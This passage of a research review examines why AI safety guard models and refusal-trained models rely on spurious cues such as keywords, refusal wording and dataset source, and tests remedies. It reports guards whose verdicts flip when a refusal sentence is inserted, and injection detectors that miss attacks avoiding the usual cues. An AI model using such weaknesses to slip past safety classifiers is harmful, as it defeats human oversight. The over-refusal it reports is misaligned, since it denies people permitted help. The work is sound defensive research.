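The researchers rate the work as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. An AI system wrote much of the code, and they checked it with an automated reviewer and spot checks instead of a detailed review. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, of which they read only some. They also matched passage length in the test data but not in the training data, so length could be a third cue. Scattered errors would not easily explain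 why the ranking is consistent over hundreds of contests, but a systematic fault in how Claude Haiku wrote the passages could affect many contests in the same way.

### Does the training objective change the winner?

The main experiments trained a model to produce a label, whereas developers train chat models to behave in certain ways. To check whether the choice of feature carries over, the researchers used an earlier set of 21 features and trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. They then observed which feature the behaviour followed on conflict cases. In every pair with a clear difference in strength, the behaviour followed the same feature as the label classifier.

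Refusal gave a similar result. The behaviour followed the classifier's feature about 92% of the time for refusing, 80% for caution and 78% for disclosure (margins of +0.83, +0.60 and +0.56, where +1 means the behaviour always follows the feature and 0 means there is no relation). This supports treating refusal fine-tuning as training a classifier.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The margins were almost identical, at +0.81 and +0.80. Reward models trained on preferences in which quality correlated with a style also followed the same ranking. The researchers conclude that the objective doesn't change which feature a model learns. But the behaviour and DPO results cover only pairs with a clear difference in strength, where the winner is least likely to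 change.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a case in which the training setup matters a great deal. They compared two kinds of reward model with the same data, loss function and starting language model. An explicit reward model computes its reward from the activations with a weighted sum, much like a probe, although the rest of the network is trained too. An implicit reward model, the kind that underlies DPO, has no separate output for the reward. Its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

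β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant.

In one test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had systematically reversed their preference.

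Implicit reward models do worse on paraphrases because their reward depends on the probability of specific tokens. If training makes "Yes" a more likely first word, other words must become less likely, possibly including the synonymous "Absolutely". Razin and colleagues also trained implicit and explicit reward models on a large general preference dataset and again found that the implicit models did worse on paraphrases and translations. On new subjects such as mathematics and code, however, the implicit models did as well or better.

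These results don't directly contradict the feature-strength study, because Razin and colleagues looked at cues in the wording of the answer that the model scores, while that study tested cues in the text that the model reads. A training method could change how much a model depends on the exact words of a response without changing which of two input features it follows. For a guard that checks responses, it might therefore matter whether the verdict comes from a separate output layer or from the probability of a word.

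Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, such as a date in the correct answer but not in the wrong one. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, which both learn from judgements of answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of examples and then in 90%.

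| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct solutions contain certain words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths, correct answers are all from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a text, correct answers contain a keyword | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions on a text, correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
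| Questions on a text, answers come from its later part | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions on a text, correct answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Writing with only three permitted words | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Accuracy was close to zero in most runs on the remaining two tasks.

The patterns most like a spurious keyword, in the first, third and fourth rows, barely changed accuracy with any method. The test measured only accuracy on ordinary questions, so the models may still have learned these patterns. A model that had learned to put a date in every answer, for example, would score just as well if its answers were otherwise correct. By far the largest drop came from data in which the correct response was always "no answer". A model can fit those data by learning to give one response to everything, which is a different fault from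 relying on a cue in the input.

The results also don't show that preference training protects a model against spurious features. DPO accuracy never fell by more than about 3 points, but Shuieh and colleagues used a learning rate nearly seven times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO. They started from models that already followed instructions, so DPO's smaller updates alone could have kept accuracy stable. The large gaps between methods, such as 55% and 78% in the first row, already existed at 10% contamination and probably have little to do with the spurious patterns.

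### Are the cues in guards simple, or only well correlated?

The cues found in deployed guards are single words, question forms and stock refusals. These cues look simple, but they also correlate strongly with the labels, so simplicity bias may not be why the guards learned them. Most safety studies measure only the correlation.

Feng and colleagues counted how often refusals had the unharmful label. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studies models trained to resist prompt injection and reports that they missed 73% to 86% of attacks that avoided the usual cues and wrongly flagged 25% to 71% of harmless content. It gives a typical explanation, that attack labels in the training data were strongly correlated with keywords, positions or specialist terms. That may well be right, but correlations this strong could mislead even a classifier with no preference for simple features.

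The search methods add a selection effect because researchers look for cues they can count, insert and delete, so they find words and fixed phrases. A guard that relied on a subtle combination of tone, length and vocabulary would be much harder to detect. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that simple features of wording and length separated honest from malicious behaviour in a public sample of records from AI agents. It describes such features as opportunities for a shortcut, and accepts a changed verdict after an edit as evidence of reliance only if the edit preserved the information relevant to safety.

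Even local mutual information (LMI), the measure Tasawong and colleagues used to find keywords, combines the two properties. LMI is calculated one word at a time, so it gives a high score to a single common word and a low score to a rule spread over many words, even if both match the labels equally often.

Some results suggest that correlation is not the whole explanation. NemoGuard is more sensitive to safe-associated words even though their link with the safe label is weaker, but NemoGuard and WildGuard differ in too many other ways for this to reveal the cause. The refusal experiments seem to count against the strictest form of simplicity bias. A guard that had learned the simplest possible sign of refusal should have reacted as strongly to "I cannot" as to "I cannot fulfill your request", but WildGuard reacted far less to the short phrase. However, the short phrase may also be a less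 reliable sign of refusal, because it can appear in answers that aren't refusals, so these experiments don't separate simplicity from correlation either.

### An experiment that would separate the two

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the complexity and reliability of a spurious feature separately in small networks. They gave the networks lists of 1s and −1s. The intended label depended on whether one group of inputs had an odd or even number of −1s, and the spurious feature was the same kind of rule on another group. The rule gets harder to learn as the group grows, so they could set the spurious feature's complexity by the size of its group and its reliability by how often the two rules agreed.

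Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations each slowed the learning of the intended feature, and even a spurious rule almost as complex as the intended one caused some delay. The effect of correlation stayed small up to a certain level and then rose steeply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, networks eventually learned the intended rule even when the spurious one was right 99% of the time.

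Hermann and colleagues used a similar design with images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour. When one shape was much larger, the network relied more on its colour even if that colour was the less reliable predictor.

A version for guard models could use city names. The researcher adds a mention of a city, such as "I live in Lisbon", to each prompt in one set of harmful and harmless prompts. In the simple version, one city goes with the harmful label and another with the harmless label. In the complex version, 50 cities go with each label, assigned at random, so the model has to memorise a hundred names. Every prompt mentions one city in the same kind of sentence, which keeps length, position and format constant. The researcher can set how often city and label agree separately from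 the number of cities.

The table shows the four basic conditions for equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the LMI each city would get for its own label.

| Cities per label | Agreement with the label | LMI of each city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 90% | 0.005 |

The researcher fine-tunes the same model on each version, then tests it on harmful prompts that mention "harmless" cities and harmless prompts that mention "harmful" ones. The researcher also trains a model on data where the city is unrelated to the label, to measure how many of these prompts the guard would get wrong even without a link between city and label.

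If only correlation matters, the number of cities should make no difference at a given level of agreement. If simplicity also matters, the guard should follow the single cities more than the groups of 50. The most informative comparison is between one city at 90% and 50 cities at 100%, because the simpler cue is less reliable there. A search by LMI would rank the single city far higher, so keyword counts can't settle the question. The researcher should repeat the test with more training data, since Marty and colleagues' account predicts that a complex cue with perfect agreement becomes worth memorising once there are enough examples.

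A last variation would test extractability directly, along the lines that Lovering and colleagues suggested. Before training the guard, the researcher teaches the model to sort the hundred cities into their two groups, using sentences unrelated to safety. This makes the groups easy for the model to read without changing the guard's training data or the correlation in them. For comparison, a second guard is trained from a model that first learned a different grouping of the same cities. If the first guard relies on the original groups more than the second does, ease of extraction is a cause of the reliance and not just correlated with it.

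## How far do findings from small networks hold in large language models?

The city-name experiment would have to use a pretrained language model, because most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from small networks that differ from a guard model in three ways. They were far smaller, and most were not transformers, the type of network that nearly all current language models use. They also started from random weights, whereas a guard model starts from a pretrained model in which some features are already easy to extract. The experiments on RoBERTa showed that pretraining can change which feature a model relies on, but the effects of architecture and size still need to be considered.

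### What transformers find simple

A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Work on what transformers find simple often uses a measure called *sensitivity*. For a rule f that gives a yes-or-no answer from a list of yes-or-no inputs, it is

sensitivity(f) = sum over inputs i of P( f changes when input i flips )

where the other inputs are random. In this invented example, the inputs record whether each of 20 words occurs in a prompt, and each word occurs half the time.

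| Rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 |
| Flag the prompt if it contains "kill" | 1 |
| Flag it if it contains at least three of five listed words | 1.875 |
| Flag it if it contains an odd number of five listed words | 5 |

In the third rule, a word changes the verdict only if exactly two of the other four are present. This happens in 6 of 16 cases, and 5 × 6/16 = 1.875.

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which transformers learned less sensitive functions than did LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. A transformer should therefore learn the "kill" rule more readily than the odd-number rule. It is less clear whether it should also prefer a keyword to harmful intent, because intent may not be a very sensitive function. Changing "bomb" to "cake" can make a request harmless, but most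 one-word changes leave the intent the same.

In their own experiments, Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of 20 to 50 bits. They added noise by flipping each bit with a fixed probability, but took the labels from the original strings. At modest noise levels, the median transformer learned majority votes of three or five bits better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also more often learned parity, which here means whether four particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. With randomly chosen rules, however, transformers typically failed on clean strings even when they were almost as accurate as possible on noisy ones.

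Noise alone can produce this failure. Suppose a prompt is harmful only if three properties all hold, each holds half the time, and the data record each one wrongly 25% of the time. Even when the data show all three, the probability that all three really hold is 0.75³, or about 42%. The most accurate rule for the noisy data therefore labels every prompt harmless. Its sensitivity is 0, compared with 0.75 for the true rule. Even a learner with no preference for simplicity would learn to label every prompt harmless.

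Peters and colleagues attribute the failure to both the noise and the transformers' bias. To test the role of the bias, they built data on which a wrong rule was about as accurate as the true one. The transformers learned the wrong rule, but not when the training loss included an extra term based on sensitivity. Parity and majority votes over an odd number of bits are exceptions because the true rule is also the best one for noisy data, so success on them is a poor guide to other rules.

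*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain fully connected networks common in research on simplicity bias. Each feature is a parity over about half the bits of a string, so a longer string makes the feature harder to learn. Transformers did better than MLPs on unreliable features but worse on long ones. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, an MLP learned a perfectly reliable 22-bit feature. A transformer with the same number of each could not learn an 18-bit one, and was at chance even on its training data. It learned the feature perfectly with ten times as many steps, so part of its apparent preference for simple features was due to slow training.

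One test resembles a safety dataset with several weak cues. It combined five short features, each matching the label 60% of the time, with a longer one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers struggled to learn the reliable feature once it had 10 bits, or 14 if the weak features were very short. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse.

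The results were more encouraging with only two features. One was right 85% of the time, while the other varied in reliability and length. With at least 80,000 examples, both the transformers and the MLPs learned to use the better feature in every case. This fits the account by Marty and colleagues, in which more data makes a longer rule worth learning. However, the transformers also trained for more steps when they had more data. They had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

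Parity may also be the wrong kind of task for predicting how a language model learns. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the fixed mathematical functions inside small transformers with ones optimised for a particular task. On addition and nested arithmetic, the modified transformers learned two to three times as fast, but functions optimised for one algorithmic task helped little on most others. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets. They conclude that algorithmic tasks need very different biases from those of a standard transformer. A transformer's trouble with parity may therefore be weak evidence of how easily it learns an abstract property of language, although these experiments also used models far smaller than current language models.

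### Does low sensitivity mean relying on a few words?

Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right measure. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much each token in a 256-token sequence influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. Ten is the most possible, but even five such tokens account for at least half the total. A standard theorem linking low sensitivity to dependence on few inputs would allow up to 1,024 such tokens, more than the sequence contains, so it does not explain this concentration.

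The first and last tokens had the most influence. This might make these models more sensitive to cues in those positions, but the experiment did not involve spurious features. A few influential tokens could also be relevant to the classification, such as "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions.

Haris and colleagues propose *noise stability* as a better measure. It adds noise to all the inputs at once instead of changing them one at a time:

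Stab(f) = E[ f(X) · f(Y) ]

Here E is an average over random inputs, and Y is a noisy copy of X whose correlation with X is ρ. Noise stability gives a tighter limit than sensitivity does on how much of a model's output depends on interactions among 15 or more tokens. For RoBERTa, the limit is about a tenth as large.

Noise stability does not reveal reliance on a single word either. A score that equals one input and a score that adds up all the inputs equally, rescaled to the same variance, both have a noise stability of ρ and the same sensitivity. A guard that relies on one keyword could therefore look as simple as one that weighs every word in the prompt, so conflict cases are still needed to tell them apart.

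### When a stronger simplicity bias helps

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) raises another objection to sensitivity measures. When the input changes, the output of a simple function with large outputs can change as much as that of a complex function, so the size of the change does not show which kind a network has learned.

Researchers adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, in two ways. In some versions they made the activation functions smoother, and in others they rescaled a step that normalises the activations. They measured the bias as the model's sensitivity to coarse image patterns divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. In one version, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

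After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images that differed from the training data and against adversarial changes designed to fool a different model. Models with a weaker bias did better against changes designed to fool them. Chang and colleagues conclude that the best strength of the bias depends on the task.

A developer who weakened a guard's simplicity bias to stop it from relying on keywords might therefore make it worse on prompts from new sources. The result is only a caution, because "simple" here means coarse image patterns, which have no obvious counterpart in text. The two adjustments may also change more than the simplicity bias.

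### Larger guards rely less on refusal wording

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of guards by size. They inserted refusal sentences at the start, middle or end of harmful responses from two datasets, and tested a smaller and a larger guard from each of three families. The smaller guard's verdict flipped more often in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The second column below averages the difference over the six combinations of dataset and position. The last two columns cover only insertions at the start of WildGuardTest responses, and show how much more often a refusal sentence flipped the verdict than a control sentence did.

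| Family and sizes | Extra flips in the smaller guard, average | Flips beyond controls, smaller guard | Flips beyond controls, larger guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 1B and 8B | 6.3 points | 16.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B and 8B | 7.5 points | 13.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B and 8B | 7.0 points | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |

The control sentences flipped both sizes about equally often, so smaller guards are not simply more sensitive to any extra sentence. But size matters less than other differences between the guards. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, had a higher flip rate at the start of these responses than any of the six guards in the table, including those with 1 billion or fewer. GuardReasoner provides the most reliable comparison of sizes because it is the only one of the three families whose two sizes are known to share a training set.

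Other comparisons mostly show the same pattern. In template tests by Jin and colleagues, the larger Llama Guard 3 was less biased against identity terms than the smaller one. Du and colleagues describe studies in which large versions of BERT and RoBERTa consistently generalised better than the base versions, and compressed models were less robust than the originals. They suggest that smaller models depend more on spurious patterns because they have less capacity. Another explanation is that larger models might make the intended features easier to extract, and these comparisons do not distinguish between the two.

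Model size made almost no difference when a cue was perfectly reliable. The LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters behaved almost identically after fine-tuning on VLGuard, where every query that began with "Share" was unsafe. Both models probably had enough capacity to recognise harm, but nothing in the training data penalised them for relying on "Share" instead.

### Feature rankings at larger sizes

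The main results of the feature-strength study came from Qwen3-1.7B, but the researchers repeated 100 of the 663 pairings on four other models. When they fine-tuned these models, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. It was 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for OLMo 2 7B, which come from other model families.

For probes, the correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 with all four models, so the features a probe relies on depend very little on model size, at least in this range. The fine-tuning ranking may change slightly as models grow, since the largest model has the lowest correlation, but the uncertainty is wide and the differences may be noise.

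The final token was also the better place to measure a feature in the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A probe there, where the model is about to answer, predicted the small model's fine-tuning ranking with a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for a probe averaged over the passage.

An overall correlation can hide changes in the few features that matter most for safety. When the researchers repeated the contests involving safety-relevant features on Qwen3.6-27B, all of these features became stronger in fine-tuning. The increase was large for harmfulness and smaller for the others, and lying largely stayed among the weak features. The gains were generally smaller with probes.

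A guard fine-tuned from a larger model may therefore be less likely to classify text by its style instead of its harm. Size may not be the only reason, because Qwen3.6-27B is also from a later generation than Qwen3-1.7B.

### Source datasets mislead probes on large models too

Fomin trained probes on language model activations to detect malicious prompts. All of the probes had an AUC above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation, but their AUC fell for every model when he left whole datasets out of training.

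| Model | AUC, datasets left out | Drop from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.829 | 16.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.910 | Not measured |

The drop looks smaller in larger models, but the two smallest models are the only ones from the Qwen family. Within that family, doubling the size reduced the drop by only about one point. The AUC hardly changed between 8 and 70 billion parameters. If size helps here, most of the benefit comes below 8 billion parameters. The smaller drop may instead come from something else that differs between the families.

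The probes would also perform very differently in use, which AUC does not show. On average, the probe on Gemma 3 27B classified 68% of prompts from left-out datasets correctly, compared with 82% for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

Of the 50 internal features with the most weight in each probe, Fomin classified 28% as dataset shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in the larger Gemma 3 27B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different companies and he used different sparse autoencoders, at different layers, to extract the features. If an autoencoder splits one concept into several features, his count could include the same shortcut several times.

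The percentages also depend on his cut-off for calling a feature a shortcut. For the Llama model, the figure ranges from 14% to 56% across cut-offs, a much wider range than the gap between the two models. That gap is only 14 features against 22, which would not be significant at the 5% level even if the features were independent random samples.

### Larger models and cues in the prompt

The best-known evidence that larger models use shortcuts more comes from models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models a prompt with four labelled examples. They added a cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label to create conflict cases.

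On average across three sentiment datasets, the cue word lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 large by 34 percentage points and that of GPT-2 base by only 1 point. But the base version had not learned the task from the examples. It was right only about half the time even without the cue, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Meta's larger OPT models give a fairer comparison because all four could do the tasks. The table shows results averaged over the three sentiment datasets and one dataset of offensive social media posts.

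| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With the word cue, this is true mainly of the largest model, which ended up less accurate than the smaller ones. With the sentence cue, accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount at every size, and the largest model remained more accurate than the smallest. On the offensive posts, the task closest to safety, OPT-13B had the largest drop with both cues.

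This need not contradict the results for guards. A larger model often picks up patterns better from a few examples, and a word that appears with only one label is such a pattern. In fine-tuning, even a small model sees enough examples to learn an easy cue, so size may matter more for how well the model learns the intended feature. The feature-strength study gives some support to this distinction. With examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar ranking of features, but its preferences were about six times weaker and it could barely do the task.

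The largest commercial models are harder to compare because their developers rarely disclose their size. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, flagged harmless prompts containing three trigger words only about 5 percentage points more often than it flagged WildGuard's harmless prompts. This is weak evidence of how a current model would behave after fine-tuning as a guard.

### Which findings carry over

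The table shows how well the main findings from small networks held in the larger models these studies tested. "Largest model" means the largest one with evidence relevant to the finding, even if the experiment was not an exact repeat.

| Finding in small networks | Largest model | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| An easy cue that is always right can crowd out a harder feature | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Yes, for the opening word "Share". Smaller pretrained models used the intended feature when it was easier to extract. |
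| Networks agree on which of several equally reliable features they prefer | Qwen3-32B | Mostly. The order was similar to that in a 1.7B model, but harmfulness became stronger at 27B. |
| The cue with the shortest description wins | Qwen3-1.7B | No. The planted word "walnut" was strong in fine-tuning and weak in probes. |
| A feature with larger values has more influence | Qwen3-1.7B | Yes for probes, and only partly for fine-tuning. |
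| Deeper networks rely more on shortcuts | OPT-13B | Not in general. Larger guards relied less on refusal wording, while OPT-13B relied more on a word in its prompt. Depth and size are also not the same thing. |
| Tests on familiar data hide reliance on a cue | Gemma 3 27B | Probably. Performance fell on new datasets at every size, but unfamiliar attacks may explain part of the drop. |
| Transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity | Gemma-2B | Unclear. A few tokens had most of the influence, but there was no comparison with another kind of network. |
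| More data helps a network learn a more reliable but harder feature | A transformer with three blocks | Yes with two features and enough training steps, but often not with five weak cues. |
| With enough data, a network memorises a complicated cue | Small image networks | Not tested in a language model. |
| Removing one cue shifts reliance to the next easiest | Small image networks | Not tested directly. The consistent ranking in Qwen3-1.7B makes it plausible. |

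## What reduces reliance on spurious features, and at what cost?

Experiments on small networks suggest that if a classifier can no longer use one cue, it may turn to the next easiest one. A remedy therefore has to make the classifier less sensitive to the cue and also more accurate on text that wasn't designed around it. Developers can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model.

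### Harmless examples that share the cue

A cue stops predicting the label if harmless training examples also contain it. Xue and colleagues tested this with their refusal triggers, which are harmless rewrites of harmful training requests. They fine-tuned Llama3-Uncensored twice on the same harmful requests, once with about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the harmless data and once with only 248 examples built from the triggers.

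| Test | Before fine-tuning | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems (GSM-8K) refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Toxic-looking harmless prompts (OR-Bench) refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) answered | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better with about one ninetieth of the data, but the model answered nearly six times as many harmful requests. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 8% to 25%. According to the paper, the method brings refusals below their level before fine-tuning, but the figures in the table contradict this.

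The maths result fits the earlier suggestion that the model trained with Alpaca had learned to answer only requests that looked like Alpaca. The matched examples look almost exactly like the harmful requests, so the model can't use a request's source to decide whether to refuse. If the earlier suggestion is right, training on the matched examples removed a dataset cue as well as the triggers.

Close resemblance seems essential. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless data from looser rewrites, which could drop one entity, event or action, the model refused 55% of general user requests, almost as many as with Alpaca.

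In the contests between 37 text features described earlier, the researchers also added training examples in which the two features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the training data. The compression account by Marty and colleagues gives a possible reason. In the invented example, the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and the full rule takes 500. With 1,000 training prompts, the full rule gives a shorter total description once about 100 of them contradict the shortcut. With 10,000 prompts, about 50 are enough. The required share falls from 10% to 0.5% while the number only halves, so ordinary data do little to dilute the counterexamples.

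The same researchers tested training data in which the counterexamples are all of one kind. In safety terms, the data would contain harmful prompts with the cue and harmless prompts with and without it, but no harmful prompts without it. A classifier could fit such data perfectly either by flagging every harmful prompt or by flagging only harmful prompts that contain the cue. After training on three of the four combinations, the classifier labeled the missing one correctly in 69% of the 663 feature pairs.

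It failed systematically when the cue was much stronger than the intended feature (a gap of more than about 12.7 in log-odds), and most failures involved safety-relevant features such as lying. The extra examples barely helped when the competing cue was leetspeak. A developer who adds only harmless prompts that contain "step by step" may therefore fix the false positives and still miss burglary questions phrased another way. Cruz and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning.

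For the detector InjecGuard, Li and Liu automated the search for cues. They had a language model write harmless prompts containing the vocabulary entries that their detector mistook for attacks, then retrained the detector with these prompts added. They report fewer false alarms on NotInject. The method doesn't require guessing which words matter, but it can't find cues in sentence form or formatting. NotInject's prompts are machine-written too, so a good score there is weaker evidence of performance on ordinary text.

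Counterexamples can't help if annotators label them wrongly. This may be why relabelling reduced dialect bias more than automatic debiasing did in the 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues. Later work on guard models has mostly accepted the existing labels and focused on spurious cues.

### Changing what the model has to produce

Kim and Kim changed only the training replies to harmful requests. When they removed the standard refusal statement and kept the explanation, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama failed to answer fell by more than half. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, the share fell less, from 59% to 40%. They also compared specific explanations, which name the action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), with generic ones, which refer only to "this kind of behavior". Llama failed to answer 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on specific explanations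 and 34% after training on generic ones. For Mistral, the rates were 17% and 31%.

A model can choose between "I'm sorry" and an answer based on a single word like "kill", but it needs more than that word to write a sentence about what the user wants to do. Requiring that sentence therefore makes the correlation between such words and refusal less useful, without removing it.

Models trained on specific explanations answered slightly more of the harmful requests in one benchmark than models trained on generic explanations (5% versus 2% for Llama, and 8% versus 3% for Mistral). Leaving out the refusal statement made almost no difference on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, where the Llama model complied with an average of 20% of the harmful requests without it and 21% with it.

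Lu and colleagues changed the model before it learned to refuse. Their method takes 250 harmless prompts that look toxic and 500 toxic ones, and trains the model so that its activations at a middle layer are similar for two prompts from the same group and different for prompts from different groups. The layers after that one stay fixed. Standard safety fine-tuning follows. The aim is to lower K, the gradient similarity through which a refusal of one prompt spreads to another. Under several assumptions, including roughly linear behaviour near the trained model, they prove a limit of the form

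size of K(x′, x) ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + small error

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, Q is a matrix of weights and c is a constant. Pushing the two groups of activations apart can lower the limit. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower similarity, but they also measured K and found that it fell substantially between the two groups.

They compared this contrastive stage with three other remedies. One adds the 250 toxic-looking prompts, with ordinary answers, directly to the safety fine-tuning data. The other two, Surgical and SCANS, adjust the finished model's activations along directions associated with refusal. The last column for each model shows how often a language model rated the remedied model's answers above the standard model's, so 50% means the two were rated equally.

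| Method | Llama 3 8B: OR-Bench answered | Llama 3 8B: safe replies to harmful requests | Llama 3 8B: answers preferred | Qwen2.5 7B: OR-Bench answered | Qwen2.5 7B: safe replies to harmful requests | Qwen2.5 7B: answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety fine-tuning | 59% | 93% | 50% | 34% | 95% | 50% |
| Toxic-looking prompts added | 59% | 91% | 50% | 53% | 95% | 50% |
| Surgical | 53% | 91% | 46% | 71% | 93% | 36% |
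| SCANS | 86% | 88% | 46% | 50% | 94% | 46% |
| Contrastive stage | 85% | 91% | 46% | 71% | 94% | 46% |

Only the contrastive stage did well on both models, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%. Adding the toxic-looking prompts did not help Llama on OR-Bench. Unlike the 248 matched examples, which did help, these 250 prompts came from XSTest and did not particularly resemble the harmful requests in training. The training data also included 20,000 Alpaca examples, which still gave the model an easy way to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

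The contrastive stage could have introduced its own spurious cue, because all its toxic-looking but harmless prompts came from XSTest and all its toxic prompts came from another dataset. A model could separate the two groups by source, which would explain why it stopped refusing XSTest prompts. The OR-Bench results are therefore more informative. Safety on five other collections of harmful requests hardly fell, which suggests that the model learned more than the style of one dataset.

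A much easier option is to say in the prompt what the classifier should detect. In the study that ranked the 37 features, the prompt named one feature, described it, and told the model to ignore everything else. In the large majority of 1,326 tests, this made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, including in most of the cases where it had previously favoured the other feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The model could evidently already recognise the weaker feature, but the training labels had left open which one to use.

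The instruction had little effect on probes, even though it came before the passage and could have changed the passage's activations. Its wording changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the text. Training a probe therefore requires counterexamples, since neither clearer instructions nor more blatant examples helped much. Naming the feature is not a complete solution for guards either. Their input often already includes a written safety policy, and several still respond to keywords and refusal wording.

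Refusal fine-tuning can also do without refusals. Chen and colleagues write the training objective for vision-language models as

(loss on unsafe data) + γ × (loss on data whose answers the model should keep)

where γ sets the balance. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the first term teaches the model to refuse unsafe queries. In *machine unlearning*, it instead erases the model's ability to give harmful answers. The team tried two existing methods. One lowers the probability of the harmful answers compared with the original model, and the other disrupts the model's internal activations on harmful material. Neither needs a refusal label that could become tied to the word "Share".

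They report that unlearning cut the attack success rate by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by over 84.20%. The approach removes the label that the cue predicted, but unsafe queries still begin with "Share" more often than safe ones. A model could learn to give poor answers to queries that begin with "Share" instead of refusing them, and counting refusals would not detect this. The team therefore also tested the models on standard image questions, though a direct check would compare the quality of answers to the same harmless question with and without "Share".

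### Correcting a finished guard

Developers who can't retrain a guard can try to cancel the cue's influence on its output. Tasawong and colleagues applied a *counterfactual correction* to WildGuard, a method that estimates what the model would predict from the cue alone and discounts that part of its prediction. WildGuard's average precision on the six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

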